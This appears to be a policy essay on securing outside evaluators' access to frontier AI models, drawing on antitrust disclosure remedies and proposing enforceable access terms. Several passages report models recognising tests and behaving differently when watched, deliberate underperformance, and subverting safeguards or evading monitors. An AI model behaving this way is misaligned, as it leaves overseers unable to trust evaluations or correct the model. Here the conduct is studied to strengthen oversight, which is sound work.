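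They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the incidents they describe did not involve outside evaluators. The LLaMA leak comes closest, but in that case Meta had distributed the model itself.

### Apollo's argument for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to see inside models because models increasingly recognise tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every black-box evaluation and still misbehave in use.

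In an Apollo experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being in an evaluation raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. This is good evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, but the researchers needed only permission to edit the model's reasoning and did not need access to its activations.

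Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model is better evidence for giving outsiders access to activations. The model said it might be in a test in 0.8 percent of cases, but in 6.5 percent Anthropic found internal signs that it recognized a test without saying so. An outsider who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed those cases.

Apollo wants evaluators to get access to a model's activations by default wherever someone could reasonably suspect that the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. If a developer can change the activations to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, evaluators should be able to do the same. They should also get the other kinds of access that the developer's own evaluations used, unless the developer shows that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit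 from these rules, but the developer knows more about the alternatives and is better placed to justify a refusal.

The security objections are stronger against changing activations than against reading them. Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. An evaluator could use this access to suppress the model's awareness of tests, but someone who stole the evaluator's credentials might use it to suppress the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A developer could reduce that risk by offering only a few fixed adjustments. Reading activations could also help an attacker design a way around the safeguards. Apollo expects isolated environments to protect developers, but acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the technical details.

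### A request for activations

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model and suspects that the model recognised many of the tests. The evaluator asks for the model's activations during the tests. The developer refuses on security grounds and instead reports that its own detector found signs of recognition in 3 percent of the tests. The evaluator can't tell how accurate the detector is. If it catches only a third of real cases and raises no false alarms, the model recognised 9 percent of the tests.

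Under the Microsoft exception, the evaluator should get most of the activations, because they are not keys and would not give anyone access to a particular system. The developer might withhold activations that show exactly when a safety filter blocks a request, arguing that they are like "enforcement criteria". The developer would make that decision itself, and someone with enforcement powers would have to challenge it.

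Under the integrity test, as the Commission applied it to Apple, the evaluator would get everything it asked for, because reading activations does not change how the model works. That is too generous for AI, because the test leaves out the best reason for refusing, which is that a leak may help attackers even if the developer's system stays intact. Under the approach the Commission took with Google's Android features, the developer could require the evaluator to obtain a certificate first, which might take longer than the evaluation.

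Under the approach taken to search data, the summary would fail as Google's first dataset did, because it protects the information by removing most of what makes it useful. An authority would probably compromise by ordering the developer to provide activations from selected layers, without customers' data, in a sealed environment open only to an audited evaluator. If the developer thought even that was unsafe, it could present its own tests, but the authority would decide.

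Apollo's parity rule would also support giving the evaluator access to activations if the developer built its detector from them, since the developer's staff must have used them. If the developer had never examined activations, parity alone would not entitle the evaluator to see them. Under most of today's private contracts, the developer decides what to disclose, and the evaluator gets the summary.

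The search-data approach fits this case best, because it accounts for the danger without letting the developer choose a protection that makes the evidence useless. But the Commission needed almost six months and 20 formal requests for information to settle the terms for one company's dataset, while an AI evaluator may have four weeks. Someone would therefore have to decide which activations evaluators can get, and where they can analyse them, before the model is ready for testing.

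## Evasion tactics and the signs that reveal them

A refusal on security grounds is one of ten ways firms have given outsiders less than a disclosure duty was meant to give them. Each has a sign that an authority or evaluator can look for. But most of these signs also appear when an honest firm has software problems or too few staff, so they are better evidence of a problem than of its cause.

### Ten ways to fall short

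The last column of the table classifies the evidence for each form of evasion at AI developers. "Observed" means a published document or a participant's own account shows the conduct, whatever the motive. "Alleged" means someone involved has complained and the facts are disputed. "Inferred" means the form is drawn from the antitrust record, not from a documented case at an AI developer.

| Tactic | Antitrust instance | AI form | Observable sign | Evidence for the AI form |
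|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading of scope | Microsoft documented the contents of messages but not their effects | The developer opens one part of training to an evaluator who has to judge a model's whole development | The evaluator has no records that bear on some of the agreed questions | Alleged at OpenAI, which disputes it |
| Large volumes of unusable material | The EU's experts thought Microsoft had padded its documents | The evaluator gets a million transcripts without dates, model versions or an index | A competent outsider cannot find a known item in a day | Inferred |
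| Fixes that do not fix | Only five of Microsoft's first 58 proposed fixes fully worked | The developer closes a fault report, but the same request fails again | Few closed reports pass when the evaluator repeats the request | Inferred |
| Delay | Microsoft's American documents were five years late | Testing ends too late to affect the decision it should inform | The dates of the request, the first working access and the decision | Observed: outside tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed it widely among its staff |
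| Price and conditions | Microsoft asked rivals for 2.98 percent of their product revenue for unpatented information | The developer charges heavily for computing, or insists on approving the evaluator's report | Qualified evaluators decline and object to the same term | Approval rights observed; high prices inferred |
| Worse service than the firm gives itself | Some banks let their own customers, but not users of other apps, log in through the bank's app | Evaluators get fewer tools or slower service than the developer's own testers | The same task takes longer on the evaluator's account, or needs a tool that only staff have | Fewer tools observed in OpenAI's pilots; slower service inferred |
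| Unjustified security claims | Google withheld nearly all unique search queries on privacy grounds | The developer refuses to show activations because someone might steal the weights | The refusal stands even if the evaluator offers to work on the developer's systems | Withholding observed; lack of justification inferred |
| Influence over the checker | Microsoft drew up the shortlist for the EU's trustee | The evaluator contests fewer redactions because it needs the developer's goodwill | The evaluator's drafts contain criticism that its report omits | Observed: METR has acknowledged the effect on its choices |
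| Discouraging staff or users from speaking | Google can act at once against a search licensee it suspects of a breach, which may deter complaints | The developer limits who may talk to evaluators, or punishes those who do | Employees stop approaching evaluators, or ask permission first | Limits observed and punishment alleged, both at OpenAI |
| Changes after the test | Bell Atlantic changed its ordering system after KPMG's trial | The public gets a later version than the one the evaluator tested | The two versions have different fingerprints, or old prompts get different answers | Observed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose early versions went to outside testers |

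A checker who relies on the firm's own account will miss several of these signs. In January 2006 Microsoft sent the court its first monthly progress report, which described its efforts to work faster. The plaintiffs responded with their own *Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments*, which added information on two matters so that the court would have "all of the relevant information". An AI evaluator can check reported fixes more directly by repeating each failed request after the developer says it has solved the problem.

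### The hardest signs to read

It is hard to prove that a company is reading an agreement's scope too narrowly when the agreement sets a broad purpose but leaves the access vague. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced that its team would assess OpenAI's models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", but "with scoped rules of access". OpenAI's description of the project, which Mowshowitz quotes, divides the work into two stages and lists what Apollo will receive in the first. In December Apollo complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to one part of one model's training, and OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

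Outsiders can't settle that from the two statements. But Apollo can compare its records with the four claims it agreed to assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one part of one model's training are directly relevant to the first claim, but only for that model, and are nearly useless for checking the third. Apollo's complaint will look premature if OpenAI supplies the other records in the second stage. If the pilot ends without them, Apollo will have been right about the scope, even if OpenAI never meant to mislead anyone.

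A security claim can be sincere and still not justify everything the developer asks for. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had mistakenly exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

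A developer could reasonably cite these incidents as a reason not to send METR its training logs. But if it still refuses after METR offers to read them on the developer's own computers, the risk of theft from METR can't fully explain the refusal.

The public usually can't apply this test to a redaction. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what the company had asked it to remove. Readers know that evidence is missing and what reason Anthropic gave, but they can't tell whether that reason covers every deletion.

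Influence over an evaluator is even harder to detect, because deciding not to write something leaves no redaction. In its spring 2026 trial, METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented. Someone who compared the draft with the published report could find those edits, but not any criticism METR might have dropped before writing the draft, unless METR had kept a list.

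Silence among employees is similarly ambiguous. Suppose six employees approach an evaluator without being asked in the month before a colleague's dismissal, and two do so in the month after. If nothing had changed and each of the eight was equally likely to come forward in either month, the chance of two or fewer in the second month would be:

(1 + 8 + 28) ÷ 2⁸ = 37 ÷ 256 ≈ 14 percent

Even a fall of two-thirds is weak evidence when the numbers are this small. Interviews might reveal more, although frightened employees may not admit their fear. The American judgment against Microsoft addressed the risk in advance by prohibiting retaliation against PC makers and independent software and hardware companies. That protected the businesses most likely to complain, but the ban still depends on someone noticing retaliation and objecting.

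Changes made after a test are easier to detect, but they are poor evidence of motive. In December 2008, while developing Windows 7, Microsoft gave the Technical Committee 30 new documents and 87 updated ones, according to *Feds Slog Through Windows 7 Documentation* (2009). Microsoft presumably didn't develop a new version of Windows to make more work for the committee, but the changes still left the earlier checks partly out of date.

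### Whether an authority should have to prove intent

The American plaintiffs agreed in May 2006 to extend the protocol section of the judgment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's report that month, they said they were not acting on any belief that Microsoft had committed "willful and systematic violations".

Judge Kollar-Kotelly gave a harsher account 20 months later, when a group of states asked her to extend most of the rest of the judgment too. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2008), she wrote that everyone had expected the documents by February 2003 at the latest. She held Microsoft "culpable for this inexcusable delay" and said it had, practically speaking, never complied with the section on protocols. She also called Microsoft "overwhelmingly cooperative" and said the extension she was granting was not a sanction.

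Those statements are consistent if a firm can fail from lack of effort as well as from dishonesty or inability. The judge saw no reason why Microsoft, with enough resources, could not have written good documents from the outset, and the events of 2006 support her view. After Microsoft added senior engineers, its fixes succeeded far more often, and the Committee found two of the first rewritten documents "of vastly improved quality".

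She had the benefit of hindsight and accepted that the project was complex and novel. But Microsoft decided how many engineers to assign to it. When a firm sets the budget, its incapacity is partly its own choice, and an authority that asks only about bad faith will overlook this.

The judge did not need to establish Microsoft's motive. The two sides disagreed about the legal test, so she applied both tests. Under one, the states had to show a significant change in circumstances, and under the other, that the judgment had not achieved its main purposes. The five-year delay satisfied both. She extended the provisions only to November 2009, not to November 2012 as the states wanted, because she thought the new documents would probably be ready well before then.

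An extension gives competitors more time with good documents but does not compensate them for the years they spent without them. The European Commission penalised the delay by fining Microsoft for each day its documents were inadequate, whatever the cause. In Epic's case against Apple, by contrast, the judge found a wilful violation, which she could do only after Epic had fought for Apple's internal records.

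Requiring proof of intent is expensive for the authority and slow. It also favours a firm that avoids finding out whether its disclosure works, since there will be no email in which anyone admits to knowing that it doesn't. And it makes delay a better bet. Suppose a firm gains €1 million for every day it delays and delays deliberately for 100 days. If the authority can prove intent in one such case out of five, the fine has to exceed:

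€100 million ÷ 0.2 = €500 million

If the authority detects every late day and can charge for each one regardless of motive, any charge above €1 million a day is enough. But an honest firm that loses 30 days to a hardware fault would then have to pay more than €30 million.

A firm that expects to be penalized for honest mistakes may promise less. Microsoft made a similar argument in 2008, warning that companies would be less willing to settle if courts extended settlements beyond their agreed terms. The judge took the point seriously and stressed how unusual the case was. The argument is stronger for AI developers, who can refuse to let evaluators in if they dislike the terms of a voluntary arrangement, but it would be weaker if the law required access.

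Ignoring intent altogether would also discard useful information. An evaluator should be more suspicious of everything else a developer selected if the developer deliberately hid one set of test results than if it lost them in a server failure.

Intent should affect some consequences and not others. An evaluator who has not seen the logs can't support a conclusion about their contents, whether a lawyer withheld them or an engineer deleted them by mistake. Any shortfall should therefore lead to extra time, a repeat test or a more limited conclusion, whatever the cause. Heavy penalties should require evidence of intent or persistent neglect, and the evaluator should also consider that evidence when deciding how far to trust the developer's other evidence.

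This will sometimes delay a product whose developer did nothing wrong. But the developer is better placed than the evaluator to prevent the delay, because it controls the servers, the staff and the release date.

### An evaluation with three problems

Suppose a contract gives an evaluator 20 business days, 60 calls a minute and the logs of the developer's own safety tests. The evaluator starts on a Monday and plans to make 300,000 calls, running its tests day and night. Three things go wrong:

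- The service handles only eight calls a minute.
- The checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the evaluator is supposed to test, arrives at the end of the twelfth business day.
- The developer sends a two-page summary in place of the logs.

The evaluator's period covers 26 calendar days, of which ten remain when the checkpoint arrives. The number of calls it can make depends on both the rate and the delay:

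| | Checkpoint on time, 26 days left | Checkpoint late, 10 days left |
|---|---|---|
| 60 calls a minute | 2,246,400 | 864,000 |
| 8 calls a minute | 299,520 | 115,200 |

The evaluator could make all or almost all of its 300,000 calls with either problem alone, but can make only 38 percent of them with both. The developer could truthfully describe each problem as manageable, so the evaluator should report their combined effect.

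A low call rate is weak evidence of bad faith, because developers' servers are often busy. The evaluator can learn more by also timing an ordinary customer's account, using another of the developer's models if the one being tested is unreleased. If both accounts slow down at the same hours, congestion is the likely cause. If the evaluator's account stays at exactly eight calls a minute even at four on a Sunday morning, someone has probably set a limit. The limit may be a forgotten default, in which case the developer should be able to raise it within a day or so of a complaint. A limit that slows only the tests for dangerous abilities would be much more suspicious.

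The late checkpoint is weak evidence too. Apollo Research notes that until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Late access was therefore ordinary practice. The evaluator should ask when the developer's own testers received the same version. If they also got it on day 12, training probably ran late. If they got it on day 2, the developer has to explain the delay of ten business days, although a slow approval process might account for it.

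Microsoft had a convincing explanation for a delay in December 2006. Its Redmond campus lost power, and it delivered a batch of documents the day after the power came back, according to *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007). Anyone could check the date of the power cut, which also affected Microsoft's own staff. The company had also discussed beforehand that its schedule had virtually no "buffer". An AI developer could make its explanation more credible by postponing the release to restore the evaluator's lost days, since the developer would be giving something up.

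A developer that provides a summary instead of the logs will find it harder to blame engineering trouble. Whoever wrote the summary presumably had the logs or detailed results from them, so the developer could probably have shared at least some of the records. It might still have a good reason to hesitate, such as customers' names in the transcripts. In that case, the evaluator could choose 50 test runs and ask to read those logs on the developer's systems, with the names removed. In 2025 METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report, and obtained further non-public evidence when it followed up on the arguments. A developer that refuses both a sample and any alternative is probably protecting something besides its customers' privacy, though it may only be a trade secret.

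If the evaluator gets the sample, it should check whether the summary's mistakes tend to make the model look safer. Suppose it finds ten mistakes and all of them do. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The real chance is higher because even honest people tend to recheck alarming figures and accept reassuring ones. Mistakes that all go the same way are therefore good evidence of bias but weaker evidence of deceit.

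The three problems together are less damning than they may seem. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the developer is deliberately obstructing it. It thinks the low rate and the late checkpoint are each 1.5 times as likely if so, and the summary twice as likely. If the three problems are independent, the odds of obstruction rise from 1:9 to:

(1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2) : 9 = 4.5 : 9

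That is a probability of 33 percent. But one overworked launch team could cause all three signs. If the evaluator counts them as one sign that is twice as likely with obstruction as without it, the probability falls to 18 percent.

A false statement about a fact the evaluator can check would change the evaluator's view much more. Suppose the developer says that nobody had the checkpoint before day 12, but its test records show staff using it on day 2. If the evaluator thinks an obstructive developer is 20 times as likely to make such a statement as a cooperative one, the probability of obstruction rises from 18 to 82 percent. The Apple judge drew a similar inference when internal documents contradicted an executive's testimony about when the company had decided on its commission. The evaluator should still ask the developer to correct the date before treating it as a lie, because the person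 who gave it may have been misinformed.

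## Terms that would make evaluator access enforceable

An evaluator who suspects obstruction can usually do little except say so. The antitrust record suggests ten terms that would make access depend less on a developer's goodwill. Some differences between AI evaluation and the antitrust cases affect how these terms should work.

### How far the comparison carries

A company that could not make its server work with Windows was losing sales, so it had a commercial reason to complain. An evaluator with poor access loses much less, and may not be invited back if it complains. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Google's licensees also depend on Google, so the contrast with antitrust is not absolute. But an access regime for AI has to collect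 evidence routinely instead of waiting for complaints, and someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluator.

Interoperability can also be tested directly, by checking whether the PC opens the file on the rival's server. A search for dangerous behaviour has no equivalent test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Even if nobody can fully test an evaluator's conclusion, the evaluator could test its access by trying to reproduce one of the developer's own results, or by looking for a fault that the developer has deliberately trained into a practice model. Success would show that the tools work, but not that the real model is safe.

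Microsoft's protocols changed slowly enough for experts to spend years on the documents, whereas an AI developer may replace the model version being tested within a week. That is a reason to tie each finding to a specific version and to agree in advance which changes require another test. Bank interfaces also change often, and the solution there was to automate the tests and repeat them.

The orders against Microsoft and Google followed findings that they had broken the law. In American law, as *Remedies and Regulation in Network Industries* explains, a remedy is what a court orders after it finds someone liable. No such finding supports a general duty on AI developers to admit evaluators, so a legislature, or a regulator it has empowered, would have to impose one. British banks, American telephone companies and the EU's gatekeepers already owe access on that basis, without anyone having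 proved a violation. The lack of a finding is also a reason to keep the burden on developers lighter than it would be for a proven offender.

### Whether the Microsoft remedies worked

Even full compliance may not achieve an order's larger purpose. The American protocol programme was meant to help rival server software grow into a platform that could threaten Windows. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, called it by far the most difficult and costly part of the judgment to implement, mainly because of the documentation. According to Page (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, the Justice Department later cited it as an example of a challenging and controversial remedy. Two dozen licensees were shipping products when the judgment expired, but Windows still dominated the PC market. In Europe, few rival server systems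 had entered the market about five years after the order.

Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee defended the American remedies as a reasonable balance between protecting consumers from illegal conduct and leaving Microsoft free to compete. Schmalensee had testified for Microsoft at the trial, so their assessment was not neutral. They also applied a different standard, asking whether the judgment dealt with the illegal conduct without doing more harm than good. A remedy can meet that standard even if rivals gain little ground.

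Nobody knows how the server market would have developed if good documents had been available in 2003. Customers might have chosen Microsoft's servers anyway, or most of them might already have decided by then. The record supports the claim that outside experts can get a firm to produce usable documents, but it is much weaker evidence that those documents restore competition.

Evaluator access has the more modest goal of giving reliable information to whoever decides whether to release a model. Better access terms would not ensure that the developer acts on that information. An evaluator could see everything it asked for and report a serious danger, and the developer could still release the model. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

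### What the developer provides before the clock starts

The developer would first give the evaluator an inventory of its models and records, signed by a named executive. The inventory would list every model version in training, in internal use or awaiting release, each with a fingerprint. It would also list test runs, monitoring logs and the internal tools for searching them. Titles and dates would usually be enough, so the inventory need not reveal the contents.

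Microsoft's own audit missed protocols that the Technical Committee later found in the source code, so the evaluator has to be able to check the list. It could collect 60 references to test runs from staff messages, meeting notes and computing bills, then look for each run in the inventory. If the inventory omitted 5 percent of all runs and the references were a random sample, the chance of finding all 60 would be:

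0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6 percent

Finding all 60 would therefore be good evidence that the list is at least 95 percent complete, although a run that left no trace elsewhere could still go undetected. The signature makes a named person accountable for omissions, as the sworn statements did for Bell Atlantic's weekly figures.

The terms would pair the inventory with a parity standard tied to a named internal team, preferably the one that assesses risk before a release. This avoids the weakness of the Google judgment, which compares licensees' service only with that of other licensees. A developer could still move its best tools to a different team, so the standard should follow the people who did the last assessment and include a fixed minimum in case their own tools were poor.

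Next, the evaluator would run acceptance tests before the evaluation period starts. In a day or two, it could run the model at the agreed rate for an hour, compare the model's fingerprint with the inventory, open 20 records of its own choosing and repeat one of the developer's tests. A delay like the one the European Commission's experts faced in getting Google's search data would then not shorten the evaluation. *Required evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes an earlier suggestion that regulation set a minimum period of outside access before release. Such a minimum would achieve little if the period could start before the evaluator can log in.

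### Faults, refusals and conversations with staff

A blocking issue is a fault that prevents a planned test. Microsoft had 60 days to resolve such issues, which is about twice the length of an AI evaluation. Access terms for AI developers would need a much shorter deadline, perhaps one business day to reply and three to fix the fault. The evaluator would decide whether a fix had worked, because most of Microsoft's early fixes did not fully work.

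A neutral panel would decide whether the developer could withhold something for reasons of security, privacy or trade secrecy. Under the American judgment, Microsoft made that decision itself. The panel would have to settle the common categories in advance, then inspect any other disputed material and rule on it within a few days, to move faster than the Commission did over Google's search data. Each side could choose one member and those two could choose a third, as they did for the Technical Committee. While the panel was deciding, the evaluator could read the disputed records on the developer's own computers, unless the panel thought that was too dangerous.

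Employees would be free to answer questions within the agreed scope, except on subjects the company had told them in writing to avoid. Written limits would spare employees the uncertainty that followed the dismissals at OpenAI. The limits would also protect the company, which could discipline anyone who ignored them. If the company dismissed an employee within a year of that employee speaking with an evaluator, it would have to give the panel its reasons.

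Evaluators also need protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop called for legal protection for outside evaluators. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for reasonable safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering.

### Appointment, money and publication

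Microsoft paid for the Technical Committee, but it could not choose most of the members, and it could not cut off the money without persuading a court. This suggests that who funds an evaluator matters less than whether the funder can withdraw the money on its own. Even an unpaid evaluator may worry about being invited back, as METR has acknowledged, so an independent body should also appoint the evaluator.

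The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would get started. A common fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer but still dependent on the industry as a whole. A compulsory levy distributed by an outside body would therefore be safer.

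The evaluator would also have the right to publish a list of what it requested and what the developer refused or removed. Contracts still vary widely on this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither and asked only for minor changes. But even an unused veto can influence a draft, because the writers know it is there.

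The Forum's letter would limit redaction to certain critical interests and put a time limit on the process. The time limit would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely, but a redaction made on time could still be permanent. An expiry date for redactions would help, since the details of a training run are probably worth less to rivals after two years.

### Later versions and late access

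A change to the model after testing, like the one Bell Atlantic made to its ordering system, would trigger a short repeat test. If the original evaluation took 300,000 calls, a 5 percent sample would be 15,000 calls and take a little over four hours at 60 calls a minute. A full retest would be necessary only if the sample gave different results or the developer had trained the model further.

Penalties would grow with each day of delay, whatever the cause. They could start low, so that a developer that quickly fixed an honest fault would pay little. In Microsoft's European case, daily fines came only after a long procedure, while Bell Atlantic's settlement set rising amounts in advance. Before a release, postponing it is probably a better penalty than a fine, because every developer values its release date and nobody has to calculate an amount.

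### Six lost days in a 20-day evaluation

Suppose an evaluator has 20 business days, starting on a Monday. It plans four days of setup, ten days of main tests, three days to follow up surprising results and three days to write the report. On day 5, an update to the developer's servers removes the model's raw reasoning from its replies. The main tests need that reasoning, so they can't start until the developer restores it at the end of day 10.

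| | No fault | Fixed end date | Clock that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Days 1–4 | Days 1–4 | Days 1–4 |
| Waiting for the repair | None | Days 5–10 | Days 5–10 |
| Main tests | Days 5–14 | Days 11–17 | Days 11–20 |
| Follow-up | Days 15–17 | None | Days 21–23 |
| Report | Days 18–20 | Days 18–20 | Days 24–26 |
| Earliest release | Day 21 | Day 21 | Day 27 |

With a fixed end date, the evaluator loses 30 percent of its total time but 46 percent of its testing time, because setup and writing take as long as before. If it makes 200 attempts a day to provoke a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 attempts, its chance of seeing the behaviour at least once falls from 86 percent in ten days to 75 percent in seven. Losing the follow-up may be worse, because if the behaviour appears on day 17, the evaluator has no time to find out whether the model did it deliberately or misunderstood the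 task.

If the clock stops during the fault, the evaluator does all the planned work and the release moves from a Monday to the Tuesday of the following week. That delay of eight calendar days gives the developer a reason to repair the fault quickly. Under the fixed date, a slow repair doesn't delay the release and may spare the developer an awkward finding.

If a fault halves the evaluator's speed, each affected day should count as half a day on the clock. If the evaluator exaggerates a fault to gain time, the developer could show its logs to the panel and get the days back. The clock also has to delay whichever use of the model creates the risk. For example, if the developer plans to give the model to thousands of its own staff on day 15, postponing the public release does nothing about the risks of internal use.

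The American plaintiffs applied the same principle on a larger scale when they extended the protocol section of the Microsoft judgment.

### AEF-1 and other proposals

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for outside evaluations, called AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to 4 December 2025 and notes that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 includes a checklist for recording an evaluation's terms and possible conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Because the standard is voluntary, an evaluator can use it to report bad terms but not to make a developer offer better ones.

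AEF-1's rules on independence also have gaps, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes. One AEF-1 question is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover people who left the developer a month ago or hope to join it. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, and METR could still answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure of this, so the problem in that case was what the question covered rather than concealment.

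AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

| Proposed term | Closest proposal or practice in AI | What the law provides now |
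|---|---|---|
| Signed inventory | Transluce's promised list of requests and refusals | The European Commission can demand documents; evaluators can't |
| Parity with a named team | The AI Evaluator Forum's letter; METR's terms at Anthropic | Nothing |
| Acceptance tests | No close equivalent | Nothing |
| Deadlines for blocking issues | The EU Code's 20 business days, which cover the whole evaluation | The Commission can set deadlines for its own access |
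| Independent appointment and funding | The clearinghouse and the common fund | The Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations |
| Publishing refusals and redactions | METR's and Transluce's agreements | Nothing |
| Neutral decision on exceptions | Transluce's right to take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Courts can review the Commission's demands |
| Protection for staff | The letter's call for candid one-on-one conversations | Whistleblower laws generally cover reports to authorities, not talks with evaluators |
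| Retesting after changes | Anthropic's own repeat of outside findings on the final Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No right for the evaluator to return |
| Penalties that grow with delay | No close equivalent | Fines for failing to cooperate with the Commission |

A developer could accept most of these terms by contract now. If it refused independent appointment or a levy, imposing them would need legislation. In the Microsoft case, a court struck down the Commission's power to make the company pay for a monitoring trustee. Without legislation, the panel's rulings and the penalties would bind only developers that had agreed to them.

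California law lets the state seek penalties from a large developer that fails to comply with its own published safety framework. If a developer wrote these terms into its framework, the state could enforce them, but the evaluator could not. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, has independent evaluation in its full title, as cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

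### Objections to the terms

Complying with these terms should be less expensive for a developer than it was for Microsoft, which needed hundreds of people to write its documents. A developer that records each model and test as it goes would not have to reconstruct the details years later, as Microsoft did. The fixed costs would still be a heavy burden for a small company, which is a reason to apply the terms only to the largest developers.

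An inventory would also help a thief, because it shows where everything is. Keeping it on the developer's systems and recording who opens it limit that risk, but someone with an employee's access can still copy or remember secrets. Working on the developer's systems also exposes the evaluator's tests to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluator has privacy too. Sealed computing environments could protect both sides, but they take time to set up, so this should be done before the time limit starts to run.

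These terms would delay some releases. Developers control the causes of most delays, but a careful developer could still lose customers to one that had refused the terms. That risk is the best argument for imposing the terms by law on all leading developers at once. Urgent security fixes should go out immediately, with the repeat test afterwards.

Evaluators might come to serve the companies they check. A favourable report from such an evaluator may be worse than no report, because it reassures people without justification. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

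Other fields have stricter rules than AEF-1. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluation could let a former employee of the developer explain how its systems work but not sign the conclusions. Anyone negotiating for a job with the developer should leave the evaluation.

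Strict rules make it harder to find enough qualified people, since many of those who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. METR's autumn assessment took 27 person-weeks. If eight developers each released four major models a year and every evaluation took as long, the work would require:

8 × 4 × 27 = 864 person-weeks a year

That is about 19 full-time people at 45 weeks each, or 77 if each model needed four such evaluations for different kinds of risk. These are small numbers for an industry of this size, but the work needs rare skills and major releases often come close together. Anthropic is already working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Some of these organisations may do other business with AI developers. The Forum's letter would not allow this if the business were significant.

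Until more evaluators are available, the full terms should apply only to models that are much more capable than their predecessors or that will have much wider access to outside systems. Minor updates could undergo only the repeat test. Developers would have a reason to call every update minor, so the body that appoints the evaluator should use the inventory to decide which updates are minor.
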